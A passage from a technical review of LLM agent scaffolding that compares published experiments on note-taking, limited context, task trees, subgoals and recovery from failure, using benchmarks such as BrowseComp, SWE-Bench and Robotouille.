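A model can produce a better procedure than a person by trying it out and revising it. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one agent studied records of another agent's attempts, worked out why they failed, and proposed changes to the skill that agent was using. A separate reviewer rejected changes that had no substance or that the agent never used. Each skill started as a template with no advice on how to do the task and went through at most four candidate revisions. With GPT-6 Luna as both agents, agents with the revised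 skills passed 60.7% of 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, compared with 56.4% for agents with skills written by people. The people who wrote the *SkillsBench* skills worked independently of the benchmark, so part of the model's advantage may come from tailoring each skill to its task.

The system also revised its own instructions for improving skills. Without that step, the success rate was 55.9%, slightly below the rate with human-written skills, so the system needed the step to outperform them.

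### Learning methods from checked solutions

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, have a classical planner learn its methods from solutions that a model writes and a program checks. Their earlier system learned a method only when the planner got stuck on a real problem. The new one practises first on small problems, in five steps:

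1. A program generates a small random problem, such as delivering a package to another city.
2. A model writes the actions that solve it, lists the larger tasks those actions accomplish, and marks which actions belong to each task.
3. The program simulates the actions and discards the solution if any action is impossible or the package does not arrive.
4. From each valid solution, the program makes a series of exercises. Each consists of one task and the state of the world in which the task came up.
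5. The planner works through the exercises from the simplest tasks to the whole job, saving a reusable method for each.

In the delivery example, the planner first learns to move a package within a city by truck and between airports by plane. By the time it attempts the whole delivery, it has methods for all the parts.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared this with exercises designed by an expert and with no practice. They used four sets of problems: deliveries, search and rescue, a factory, and the deliveries again with meaningless names replacing familiar words. Without practice, the planner failed on medium and large problems in the factory and the renamed deliveries because it used up its limit of 30 calls to the model. The model often suggested steps that made sense for the current task but led to a dead end later. The planner then had to go back one decision at a time, calling the model again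 at each.

After practising on its own exercises, the planner could solve these larger problems. The practice problems in the factory averaged 54 facts and the largest test problems had 2,082, so its learned methods worked on problems almost 40 times the size. With the expert's exercises, it learned everything it needed before the test and made no further calls to the model.

Practice did not always save tokens. In the two easier sets, ordinary deliveries and search and rescue, the planner used more tokens in total with the automatic exercises than without practice, because the model first had to solve the training problems. The extra tokens would be easier to justify if the planner were going to solve many problems of the same type.

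This approach still needs people to describe formally what each action needs and changes, and to define the larger tasks with their preconditions and effects. The system learns how to divide those tasks. ProcLLM has no such descriptions of its actions, so it would have to run a model's practice solutions and test the results.

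## Controlled experiments: what the agent remembers and how plans are laid out

The ProcLLM trials cannot show how much the missing history hurt the agents' performance, or how much of the improvement came from the plan rather than from reminders to take notes. Experiments on other agents come closer to separating these effects, although most of those agents saw more of their past than ProcLLM's agent does.

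### Rewriting the notes at every step

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing a last-action agent. Its web-research agent sees only the question, its own report, its last action and the result of that action. With each new action, it also rewrites the report, replacing the old version. It has no task tree or list of earlier commands. Unlike ProcLLM's agent, it takes no extra steps to write notes and cannot put off writing them.

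Chen and colleagues trained this agent and a full-history agent on the same data, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested both on six benchmarks of difficult questions. The full-history agent had a context limit of 64,000 tokens, compared with 40,000 for the other agent.

| Agent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full history | 36.5% |
| Full history, with the other agent's searches added to its training data | 41.9% |
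| Report and last result, supervised training only | 45.5% |
| Report and last result, with reinforcement learning as well | 49.1% |

The shorter context does not account for all of the 12.6-point gap between the first and last rows. The full-history agent gained 5.4 points by learning from the other agent's searches, with no change to what it could see, so some of the gap came from better search habits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs, added 3.6 points to the agent with the report. If the full-history agent had only supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples, the fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which also differ by 3.6 points.

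Chen and colleagues ran a more convincing test, which involved no training. They prompted OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to work in this way and compared them with the same models in an ordinary loop that keeps the whole transcript. On every benchmark tested, both models did better with the report and only their last action than with their full history. The largest gains were on BrowseComp, which requires long searches for obscure facts, where o3 gained 12.7 points and DeepSeek 19.2.

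The design also allows very long runs. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions rose from 3.5% with a limit of two turns to 42.5% with a limit of 2,048, though the main text gives 5.5% and 50.1%. Even with the highest limit, the agent used about 80 turns on average. The paper did not test a full-history agent at that limit for comparison.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its own notes. Its context holds at most two recent summaries, two queries and one search result. The researchers created long jobs by joining unrelated questions, trained the model on pairs of questions, and tested it on as many as 16 at once. The table gives the average number of questions answered exactly right.

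| Questions in the job | MEM1, 7B | Qwen 14B, full history | Qwen 7B, full history | Qwen 7B, short context, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

With 16 questions, MEM1 got more than three times as many right as a model twice its size, though it still missed 14 of them. The 20-turn limit allowed little more than one search per question. The 14B model's context peaked at about 3,800 tokens, so it had not run out of space. But none of the full-history agents had MEM1's practice at handling several questions at once, so its training may explain much of the difference. The last column is a better test of the short context alone, which made almost no difference to a 7B model without that training on two questions and helped it slightly on 16.

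In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4o's average score fell from 25.5 with full history to 13.8 with MEM1's short context. A version of MEM1 trained on WebShop scored 70.9, about the same as AgentLM-13B, a larger full-history model trained as an agent (70.8).

So o3 gained from much the same kind of context that halved GPT-4o's score. The two tests used different tasks, prompts and models, so we can't tell why from these results. The reason may be that an agent doing web research can forget most of the pages it opens, while a shopping agent has to compare products it saw several pages ago.

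Zhou and colleagues also told the agent how many turns it had left, because an agent that cannot see its past may not know when to stop. ProcLLM's prompt doesn't include this count.

Other researchers update the notes less often or give them more structure. *ClueFlow* (2026) describes one system that summarises a whole search attempt before starting the next, and another that keeps a table of candidate answers and fills in its empty cells. ClueFlow itself links each change in the agent's notes to the browser action that supports it. If ProcLLM linked a flight's price to the search that found it in the same way, the completion check could catch a copying error.

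### Who decides when to write

IterResearch's agent has to update its notes with every action, while ProcLLM's agent chooses when to write. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. Their agents could see the whole conversation but lost their private reasoning after each turn, as happens in many chat products. An agent hosting Hangman may therefore pick a word in its reasoning and have no record of it when the player guesses a letter.

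Baldelli and colleagues prove that such an agent cannot reliably keep a secret word and also answer consistently. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The right answer depends on which word the agent chose, but its context is the same either way, so it must give the same answer for both words. The same limit applies to any last-action agent whose notes do not distinguish two histories.

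The researchers let each game run for four turns and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the agent to reveal its word. In the others they named five candidates that fitted the clues, including the revealed word, and asked whether each was the agent's word. The agent passed if it said yes only to the revealed word. The table gives the pass rates over 50 games, using the version of the notes that the agent rewrote in full at each update.

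| Model | Conversation only | Notes, when the agent chose to write | Notes, updated every turn | All private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 2% | 50% | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12% | 72% | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 78% | 100% | 98% |

GPT-oss-120b, which repeatedly reread documents without taking notes in the ProcLLM trials, kept its word far more reliably here when the scaffold made it update its notes every turn. Qwen3 32B went from 12% to 92%, so it could write good notes but had rarely done so at the right time. Compulsory updates did better in 22 of 24 comparisons across two tasks, four models and three ways of editing the notes.

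This supports the suspicion that much of the benefit GPT-oss-120b got from a task tree came from having to write things down. It also suggests that requiring updated notes with every action would be a simpler remedy.

The notes were short, usually under 100 tokens, while keeping all the private reasoning took about ten times as much text. Four existing memory systems, which store and search past conversation, did no better than the conversation alone, with pass rates between 0% and 14% on Hangman. They had nothing useful to retrieve because the secret word had never appeared in the conversation.

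In the second task, the agent played a patient with a secret illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. GPT-oss-120b again did best with compulsory notes, scoring 96% against 26% with the conversation alone. But Qwen3 32B scored only 18% with compulsory notes and 16% with all its reasoning kept. It often failed by naming the illness, which more memory cannot prevent.

### What a summary leaves out

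Regular notes help only if they contain the right facts. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's history with a running summary of at most 25 tokens and left the model, instructions and current observation unchanged. This is close to what a last-action agent sees. However, they say the model that wrote the summary had access to the full history, although their formula gives it only the previous summary and the latest step. If it did have the full history, it could restore a fact that an earlier summary had left out, which ProcLLM's agent cannot do.

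The first experiment used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks. Seven of eight models scored higher with the summary, and four of those gains were statistically significant. The largest Qwen model's score (32 billion parameters) rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means a solved puzzle. The agents had nothing to remember, because the current position of the disks contains everything a player needs. They scored higher because the summary removed distractions.

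Results were less consistent on Messenger, a game in which the agent collects a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy. With summaries, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.53 to a perfect 1.00; without them, it tended to wander back and forth. Llama 3.1 8B also improved, but the smallest model did significantly worse and two of the largest did slightly worse. Some summaries mentioned that objects were nearby without recording how far away they were.

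Five navigation tasks produced no significant differences in either direction. In some failed runs on these tasks, the summary contained a false note that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent stopped early because it treated the task as complete. So even without a checker, a false note can have the same effect as a false pass.

To measure how much the models lost through poor summaries, Wong and colleagues used a program to generate an exact summary for the Tower of Hanoi.

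| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Exact summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The two larger models gained more from the exact summary than from their own summaries, while the smallest could not use it at all. These small differences need some caution because Llama's full-history score was 0.03 in the main experiment and 0.15 here, a difference as large as its gain from the exact summary.

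The format of the information also mattered, and plain English was the safest choice overall. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on the Tower of Hanoi with an English description of the disks but 0.27 when it got the same facts as a structured list of the kind programmers use. ProcLLM stores its task tree in such a format but shows the agent the current task as an English sentence.

### Subgoals and memory in the same experiment

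Hu, Chen and colleagues varied the plan and the memory separately in *HiAgent* (2024, presented at ACL 2025). Their agent writes itself one subgoal at a time and sees every action and result from the current one. When it finishes a subgoal, the scaffold replaces those details with a short summary that also records whether the agent achieved it. The agent can ask to see the details again. It therefore remembers much more than a last-action agent, but it loses the most detail when it moves between subgoals, the points at which ProcLLM moves to a new task.

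With GPT-4-turbo and a limit of 30 steps, HiAgent had an average success rate of 42% across five kinds of task, double the 21% of an ordinary full-history agent, and its context was 35% shorter. Success rose from 30% to 60% on Blocks World but stayed at 50% on a task of carrying objects between rooms.

To separate the effects, Hu and colleagues tested several versions on Tyreworld, in which the agent changes a car's flat tyre. Progress is the average share of goal conditions the agent met.

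| What the agent saw | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no subgoals | 10% | 39% |
| Full history, with subgoals | 40% | 67% |
| Summaries of finished subgoals, details on request | 60% | 76% |
| Summaries of finished subgoals, no details on request | 50% | 77% |
| Only the last result of each finished subgoal, details on request | 30% | 68% |
| Only the last result of each finished subgoal, no details on request | 30% | 62% |

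Writing subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained in success and about three-quarters of the gain in progress. Summarising finished subgoals accounts for the rest. Because the agent wrote its own subgoals, this improvement did not depend on expert knowledge, whereas some of ProcLLM's improvement may have.

The last two rows are most relevant to last-action agents. When the scaffold kept only the final result of each finished subgoal, the agent did worse than with summaries and no better than with its full history. Dividing the task into subgoals did not make up for the missing summaries.

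The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten Tyreworld problems. If so, the rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of two problems, which chance could easily explain. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overall improvement in progress across the five kinds of task (p ≈ 0.00002), but that comparison changes the subgoals and the memory together.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined the same two ideas in an agent that builds engineering simulations. The agent follows a plan of stages and steps, and each step has an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. The scaffold rebuilds the agent's context from files whenever the agent switches between writing, checking and repairing a step. Between those points the agent keeps its transcript. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs on six problems, and its context stayed within bounds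 however long the run was. This is good evidence that an agent can do demanding technical work with a checked plan and a regularly rebuilt context, but the overall success rate does not show how much either part contributed.

### Grouped and ungrouped instructions

HiAgent's subgoals changed both how the agent divided its work and what it decided to do. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) kept the steps the same and changed only their layout. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a task in Google Slides, usually with a recording of the clicks and keystrokes that would complete it. Some recordings listed the steps one after another, while others grouped them under headings such as "Open text box tool".

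The researchers used 43 vague requests, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 precise ones. They ran each request three times per format and counted it as a success in that format if at least two runs passed.

| Recording shown to the model | Vague tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 43 (76.7%) |
| Plain list of steps | 37 (86.0%) |
| Plain list, with a type label on each step | 37 (86.0%) |
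| Steps grouped under named subgoals | 39 (90.7%) |
| Grouped steps, with preconditions, postconditions and parameters | 39 (90.7%) |

On the precise tasks, the model succeeded 36 or 37 times out of 42 with every format. It could already carry out a clear request, so it did not need the information in the recording.

On the vague tasks, the grouped format did better than no recording on six tasks and worse on none, which is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that grouping itself helped is much weaker. The grouped and plain versions had different outcomes on only four of the 85 tasks, and grouping did better on three of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than 60% of the time. Most of the improvement on vague tasks came from having the steps at all, which agrees with Schabert and Peters's finding that a procedure's content matters more than its delivery.

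One example shows how grouping might help. In the recording, adding a text box took four keyboard actions to search a menu. These looked like unrelated steps in the plain list, and the model sometimes copied them incorrectly. It copied them correctly when they were grouped under a heading that named their purpose.

Preconditions and postconditions made no measurable difference, but this is little evidence about ProcLLM's effects. The model in this experiment wrote its whole plan in one call, and a program then carried it out. The model never saw an intermediate result, so it could not test a condition. It also had no history that could be withheld, so the experiment tests only plans.

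### Plans and history in coding agents

The largest of these experiments covers both memory and plan layout. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a programming scaffold and switched its parts on and off. They tested it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and with the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5, on the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified and the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

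With the planning tool on, the agent writes a plan at the start and can revise it at any time. The scaffold shows it the latest version before every turn. The ProcLLM trials did not include a similar condition, in which the whole plan is in the prompt but the agent doesn't write it. The scaffold doesn't check whether the agent is moving on too soon, and the agent may not follow the plan it wrote.

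The context-management baseline kept the whole history and ended the run if that history exceeded the limit. Four alternatives deleted old results, summarised them, or did both. All four kept the latest turns word for word, so even the most restricted agent saw more than its last action.

The table gives the change in success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, in percentage points. The first two columns compare the average of the four alternatives with the baseline. The researchers tested planning only with the 128,000-token limit.

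| Model | Context management, 32,000-token limit | Context management, 128,000-token limit | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +30 | +4 | −3 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | +48 | +6 | −2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +52 | 0 | 0 |

Planning significantly improved only the weakest model, from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, half of this model's runs ended within about five turns, and 69% ended before it had edited any code. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 28% of runs ended without an edit. Much of the plan's value came from keeping the model working. Planning also raised the average cost per task from two cents to nine.

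For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30%, mostly because the agents tested less after making an edit. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, which is within the range of chance, but a designer might still hesitate to accept less testing in exchange for a shorter run.

Context management helped mainly by preventing runs from hitting the context limit. When the limit was 32,000 tokens, 79% of the baseline's SWE-Bench runs hit it, compared with 9% when it was 128,000. None of the managed runs hit the limit. As overflows became rarer, the average benefit of context management fell from 36 points to under three.

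On SWE-Bench, agents did better with a large context than with a small one when neither overflowed. Using the method that combined deletion with summaries, all four models solved more issues with the 128,000-token limit than with the 32,000-token limit. Nemotron-3 550B, for example, rose from 55.6% to 65.8%. Two of the four models did better with the smaller limit on Terminal-Bench, but 89 tasks are too few to make much of that. These results count against Hsiao and colleagues' assumption that a narrower context improves an agent's choices, at least for programming, where an agent may need the exact text of code it read earlier.

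Two of the methods also let the agent recover deleted results. The models rarely did so, and Fan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. A coding agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a command instead.

### Strong models, plans and notes

In these experiments, stronger models needed less help with planning. The coding plan improved only the weakest model's success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from a recorded procedure when the request was clear. GPT-4-turbo benefited from subgoals on the tyre task, but it dates from 2023 and is much weaker than any leading model of late 2026. A plan may still help a strong model when it contains information the model lacks, such as what a particular user means by "professional".

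Stronger models still need external memory. With the smallest context limit, the stronger coding models gained most from context management. Qwen3 235B passed only 12% of Hangman games without notes, because a model cannot recover a word that is missing from its context. Stronger models are also better at using notes. When models could choose when to take notes, Qwen3 235B passed 78% of games and the 32B model passed 12%. A designer can therefore leave more of the note-taking to a strong model, but still has to give it a place to store notes.

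For a scaffold like ProcLLM's, this suggests trying compulsory notes before a detailed task tree. Notes would take less work to set up, since nobody has to write a procedure for each type of problem, and they address the failure that stopped GPT-oss-120b. However, none of these experiments compared the two in the same last-action agent. The best results for such an agent also come from web search, where it can safely forget most of what it reads. The coding results suggest keeping more of the history, whenever it fits, for work that depends on exact earlier details.

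## Controlled experiments: recovering from failure

Notes and plans make mistakes less frequent, but an agent that takes a hundred actions will still make some. When a completion check rejects a task in ProcLLM, the scaffold only shows the agent the checker's feedback and lets it try again. The feedback lasts for one action unless the agent saves it in its notes. Once a task passes, the scaffold never reopens it, and the rest of the tree stays as its author wrote it.

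Retrying helps when the mistake is in the current task and the agent can fix it there. It helps much less when the mistake is in a task that has already passed, or in the tree itself. Hsiao and colleagues report how many problems their agents solved but not how often a retry fixed a rejected task, so the value of even this simple form of recovery is unknown.

### How an early mistake spreads

In an invented variation on the Detroit booking, the user wants to fly out on 5 March and back on 7 March, but the agent misreads the request and writes 6 March in its notes as the departure date. The checker compares the notes with the request, so it should flag the error, but this time it gives a false pass.

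| Task | What the agent does | Could the check catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Take notes on the trip | Writes 6 March | Yes, but it misses it |
| 3 and 6. Understand the tools | Nothing that depends on the date | No, the checker does not receive the request |
| 4. Choose a departing flight | Searches for flights on 6 March | Yes, the checker receives the notes and the request |
| 5. Choose a returning flight | Finds a suitable flight on 7 March | Perhaps, but the effect concerns only the return flight |
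| 7. Choose an accommodation | Plans for one night instead of two | Perhaps, if the checker works out the dates |
| 8. Process the user's request | Copies the bookings into the answer | No, the answer contains no dates |

The checker is most likely to catch the error in task 4. But even if it rejects the flight, the agent may not recover fully. The agent reads the feedback, changes the date in its search program and runs the program again. The search result then replaces the feedback. The agent adds the correct flight to its notes and passes the check. Unless it also overwrites the old entry, the notes still give 6 March as the departure date, and the agent may rely on that in task 7. It can correct its notes at any time, but the scaffold does not send it back to task 2 or repeat that task's check.

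If the checker also misses the error in task 4, the run will probably end with every task marked as passed but the flight booked for the wrong day.

To recover properly, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to its source, and redo whatever depended on it. Other systems have addressed parts of this.

### Repairing a plan from the point of failure

Classical planners have a model of every action, so they can work out which later steps a failure affects. *HTN Replanning from the Middle* (Bansod, Patra and colleagues, 2021) presents IPyHOP, a planner that uses this to repair a plan during execution.

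The IPyHOP paper illustrates the difficulty with a plan of 12 actions grouped under three tasks, in which the seventh action fails. Redoing only the task that contains the failed action may not be enough, because the 11th action, under a later task, needs something the seventh was supposed to provide, and a different way of doing the earlier task might not provide it. IPyHOP therefore discards the plan for everything after the failed action, goes back to the most recent choice of method, and plans forward again from the current state of the world. If no other method works there, it goes back further. This requires keeping the whole task tree, whereas many HTN planners return only the list of actions.

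The program that carries out the plan also simulates the remaining actions as it runs. If the simulation predicts a failure, the program requests a repair before the agent reaches the action that would fail.

Bansod and colleagues compared repair from the point of failure with an older strategy, which calls the planner again with the original tasks and the new state. The older strategy can make an agent repeat finished work or get stuck in a loop. They tested both strategies from 1,000 random starting positions in each of two simulations, with 11 runs per position. In one simulation, drones and ground robots searched for disaster victims and treated them. The older strategy failed on 493 of the 961 solvable problems, while repair failed on 29. In the other, an underwater robot earned about the same reward with either strategy, but repair had a lower total action cost.

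This evidence for a recovery method is unusually direct because both strategies used the same task methods and action descriptions. The researchers had written these with the older strategy in mind.

ProcLLM could not use this repair method unchanged. With only one method per task, it has no alternative to try, and without action models it cannot simulate the rest of a plan. The repair also starts from an action that has failed or will fail, but no action fails in the Detroit example, since the search program runs and the flight on 6 March exists.

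### Fallback branches

A task tree can include alternatives to try when a subgoal fails. In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent that finds its task too complex divides it into subgoals and chooses how to combine them. In a sequence, every subgoal must succeed. In a fallback, the agents try the subgoals in order until one succeeds. A third option runs all the subgoals and takes a majority vote on whether the group succeeded.

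Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree mainly on 100 household jobs in a simulated home, where an agent sees only what is near it. They compared it with ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps its whole transcript. Both agents had examples from earlier successful runs and a shared record of where they had seen objects. When the job was to put wine and juice on the coffee table, ReAcTree used fallbacks to search one room after another and found the wine in a bedroom, while the ReAct agent never left the kitchen. With Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree completed 61% of the jobs and ReAct completed 31%.

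The researchers also removed the fallbacks, which gives a fairly direct test of their value. The table shows the percentage of jobs completed.

| Model | Sequences only | Sequences and fallbacks | All three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 36 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46 | 61 | 61 |

Fallbacks helped all four models, by 10 to 23 points, while the majority vote added almost nothing. Part of the gain may have come from better examples, because the researchers collected new successful training runs for each version, and the version without fallbacks probably had fewer successes to learn from. The tasks also suited fallbacks, because when an agent looks for an object in one room after another, the first attempt often fails and the next one is obvious.

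ReAcTree failed 39 jobs with Qwen 2.5 72B, only four of them because the agent had divided the work wrongly. In the rest, it searched badly (13), confused or overlooked objects or repeated irrelevant actions (12), or misunderstood a vague request (10). Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot revise a wrong division and has only a limited ability to recognise its own failures. A fallback starts only after an agent reports that it has failed, so it would not help with an error the agent does not detect.

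### Revising the rest of the plan

*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model reconsider its plan after every subtask, whereas whoever writes a fallback has to foresee what might go wrong. The model writes a full list of subtasks and starts on the first, dividing it further if necessary. When that subtask ends, whether or not it succeeded, the scaffold puts the parent task's remaining subtasks and the model's latest reasoning about them back into the context. The model then revises the list before continuing. If it proposes an impossible action, the scaffold gives it hints and asks it to repair the list. If the list runs out, the model has to confirm that the parent task is complete or add more subtasks.

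ProcLLM's agent also returns to a parent task after finishing its subtasks, but it gets the same description of the parent every time and cannot add or remove subtasks.

The main test was Robotouille, a cooking simulator whose recipes need between 10 and 82 actions. Every action finishes immediately in one kind of recipe, while in the other some actions take time, so the cook should do something else while waiting. In *HaReCAP*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with a different model. The table shows the percentage of recipes completed.

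| Model | Recipes | ReAct | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No waiting | 38 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | With waiting | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | No waiting | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | With waiting | 6 | 46 |

A common failure in Zhang and colleagues' runs began when an agent had to cut an onion but found a lettuce on the chopping board. The ReAct agent repeatedly put the onion on top of the lettuce and took it off again. The ReCAP agent detected the loop, returned to the larger task and moved the lettuce to an empty table.

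ReCAP's advantage was smaller on shorter tasks. It completed 91% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, compared with 84% for ReAct. The two tied at 63.5% on a fact-checking test that needed ten actions or fewer.

These results compare two whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of revising the plan. Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating it with a test on one recipe, a cheeseburger. ReCAP completed it in 80% of runs. When the scaffold returned only the names of the remaining subtasks, without the model's reasoning, the rate fell to 55%. All the rates in this test are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 runs per version. If so, the difference is five runs and could plausibly be due to chance. No version kept the division into subtasks but prevented the model from revising them.

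Revising so often made ReCAP cost about three times as much as ReAct on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of ReCAP's model calls only turn a subtask such as "pick up onion1 from board1" into the exact command that the simulator accepts. They collected rules for these conversions from successful runs and skipped the model call whenever a rule pointed to exactly one legal action. This saved 15% to 18% of the tokens on recipes that both versions completed, and success rates hardly changed.

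The method also depends on the model's judgement, because nothing outside the model checks its revisions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ReCAP with Qwen3.5-9B completed only 32% of the recipes that involved no waiting and 5% of those that did. They note that failed runs often involve recovery loops, in which the agent keeps trying to correct its course without success.

### Replanning only the active subtask

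Revising the whole remaining plan may disturb parts that were fine. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, describe Task-Decoupled Planning, which tries to avoid this. One model call divides the job into subtasks and records their dependencies. The model working on a subtask sees that subtask's description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and the actions taken so far within it. If something unexpected happens, the system rewrites the plan for that subtask without changing the others.

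In one example, the user wants to travel from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois. The agent chooses the cities first and then looks for flights, but there is no return flight from Peoria on the planned date. The system replans within the transport subtask and considers other ways to travel, while the search for accommodation continues unaffected.

That may be the wrong repair, since choosing a different city might be better. After each batch of subtasks, a second step reviews the whole graph and can rewrite, add or remove unfinished subtasks. But it does not reopen the finished choice of Peoria, just as ProcLLM would not reopen the notes with the wrong date.

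Li and colleagues tested Task-Decoupled Planning with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o. Its clearest benefit was that it wrote 70% to 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act, which revises a single plan for the whole job. It also did better on both tests in that comparison. With DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, it answered 73% of 100 multi-step questions correctly, compared with 57% for Plan-and-Act.

Task-Decoupled Planning was not clearly more successful than ReAct. ReAct answered 72% of those questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73% with GPT-4o, where Task-Decoupled Planning answered 69%. In a simulated science laboratory, Task-Decoupled Planning scored higher than ReAct with one model and lower with the other. On the full *TravelPlanner* benchmark, it met every requirement on one of 120 requests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and on none with GPT-4o, so its repairs rarely led to a fully acceptable trip. Li and colleagues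 do not report a version without local replanning, so the savings could also come from the shorter contexts.

### Dividing tasks late and rebuilding the tree

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough tests of recovery in a task network for language models. Its system delays decisions about the tree until it has the information to make them, and if the tree still fails, it builds another.

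A language-model planner maintains the tree. It can divide a task only after that task's dependencies have returned their results. It then reads summaries of those results and either divides the task or marks it as ready to carry out. Each task at the bottom of the tree goes to an orchestrator, another model call, which sends out up to three workers at a time to research the question or check a proposed answer. When all of a parent task's subtasks have returned, the system combines their results into the parent's result.

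One question in the tests asked when a certain radio station first broadcast. The clues led from a 1993 role-playing supplement to one of its authors, who had written a children's book in 2015, and then to that author's father, who had a radio programme. The planner waited until a worker had identified the supplement's four authors, then created a task to find out which of them had written a children's book. A version that planned everything in advance did not have the names, so it searched for any children's author with role-playing credits and compared the results with the supplement's authors afterwards. Both versions found the right answer, 1980, but the one that waited used 15 workers instead of 20.

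HTN-Orchestrate also continues when a task is unfinished, whereas in ProcLLM one such task can block the whole run. HTN-Orchestrate labels each result to show whether it settles the question, then goes on to later tasks either way.

If the system cannot settle the main question with its current tree, it can rebuild the tree once, in four steps:

1. It stops the remaining work and collects the findings so far, including those from unfinished tasks.
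2. It keeps only the claims that come with an exact quotation and a source.
3. It gives the planner these claims, the questions that are still open and the reason the first attempt stopped.
4. The planner builds a new tree for the original question. The old findings inform it, but no new task counts as done because of them.

In one case, the system had to find the third song on a music blog's list of 24, dated 27 December. Its first task tree ran out of time without finding the post. The system then built a new tree, keeping its candidate albums, the blog's weekly features and the posts it had already rejected. The new tree included a search based on the weekly feature and a task to match the album to the list. Its search for the post found the list and the correct song, "Serial Killer" by Tobin Sprout. A version that could not rebuild its tree incorrectly answered "Silent Night". The successful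 run used 72 workers, four times as many as that version.

### How much late division and rebuilding add

Deng and colleagues compared HTN-Orchestrate with three other scaffolds that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, the results were:

| Scaffold | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one agent | 73.93% |
| DeepSeek Harness, one agent | 80.33% |
| Agent Team, one lead agent with parallel helpers | 87.28% |
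| HTN-Orchestrate | 89.73% |

The agent team, which has no explicit task tree, already achieved most of the improvement over ReAct. HTN-Orchestrate answered 31 more questions correctly than the agent team. With only one run per question, that difference is close to the limit of what chance could produce. HTN-Orchestrate also beat the agent team on four tests of scientific reasoning and research, by 3.3 to 10.2 points.

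To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran each version on the same 200 BrowseComp questions.

| Version | Correct | Right only in the full system | Right only in this version | Questions with a rebuild | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 184 (92.0%) | – | – | 35 | 25 minutes |
| All tasks divided in advance | 181 (90.5%) | 8 | 5 | 45 | 30 minutes |
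| One worker per task, no orchestrator | 179 (89.5%) | 12 | 7 | 64 | 18 minutes |
| No rebuilding | 179 (89.5%) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 28 minutes |

Every change reduced accuracy, but only by three to five questions. If late division made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur about 58% of the time. If rebuilding made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. The results are consistent with each part having a small benefit or none.

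Late division had limited opportunity to help, because the planner used earlier results to divide a task on only 57 of the 200 questions. Even so, the system took longer, used more workers and had to rebuild more often when it planned in advance, as one would expect if its early guesses about the tree were often wrong.

The full system rebuilt its tree on 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly, but most of those 27 did not need rebuilding. The version without rebuilding got only nine questions wrong that the full system got right, so it must have answered at least 18 of the 27 correctly. When that version runs out of options, it still writes an answer from the evidence it has found, and that answer is often correct.

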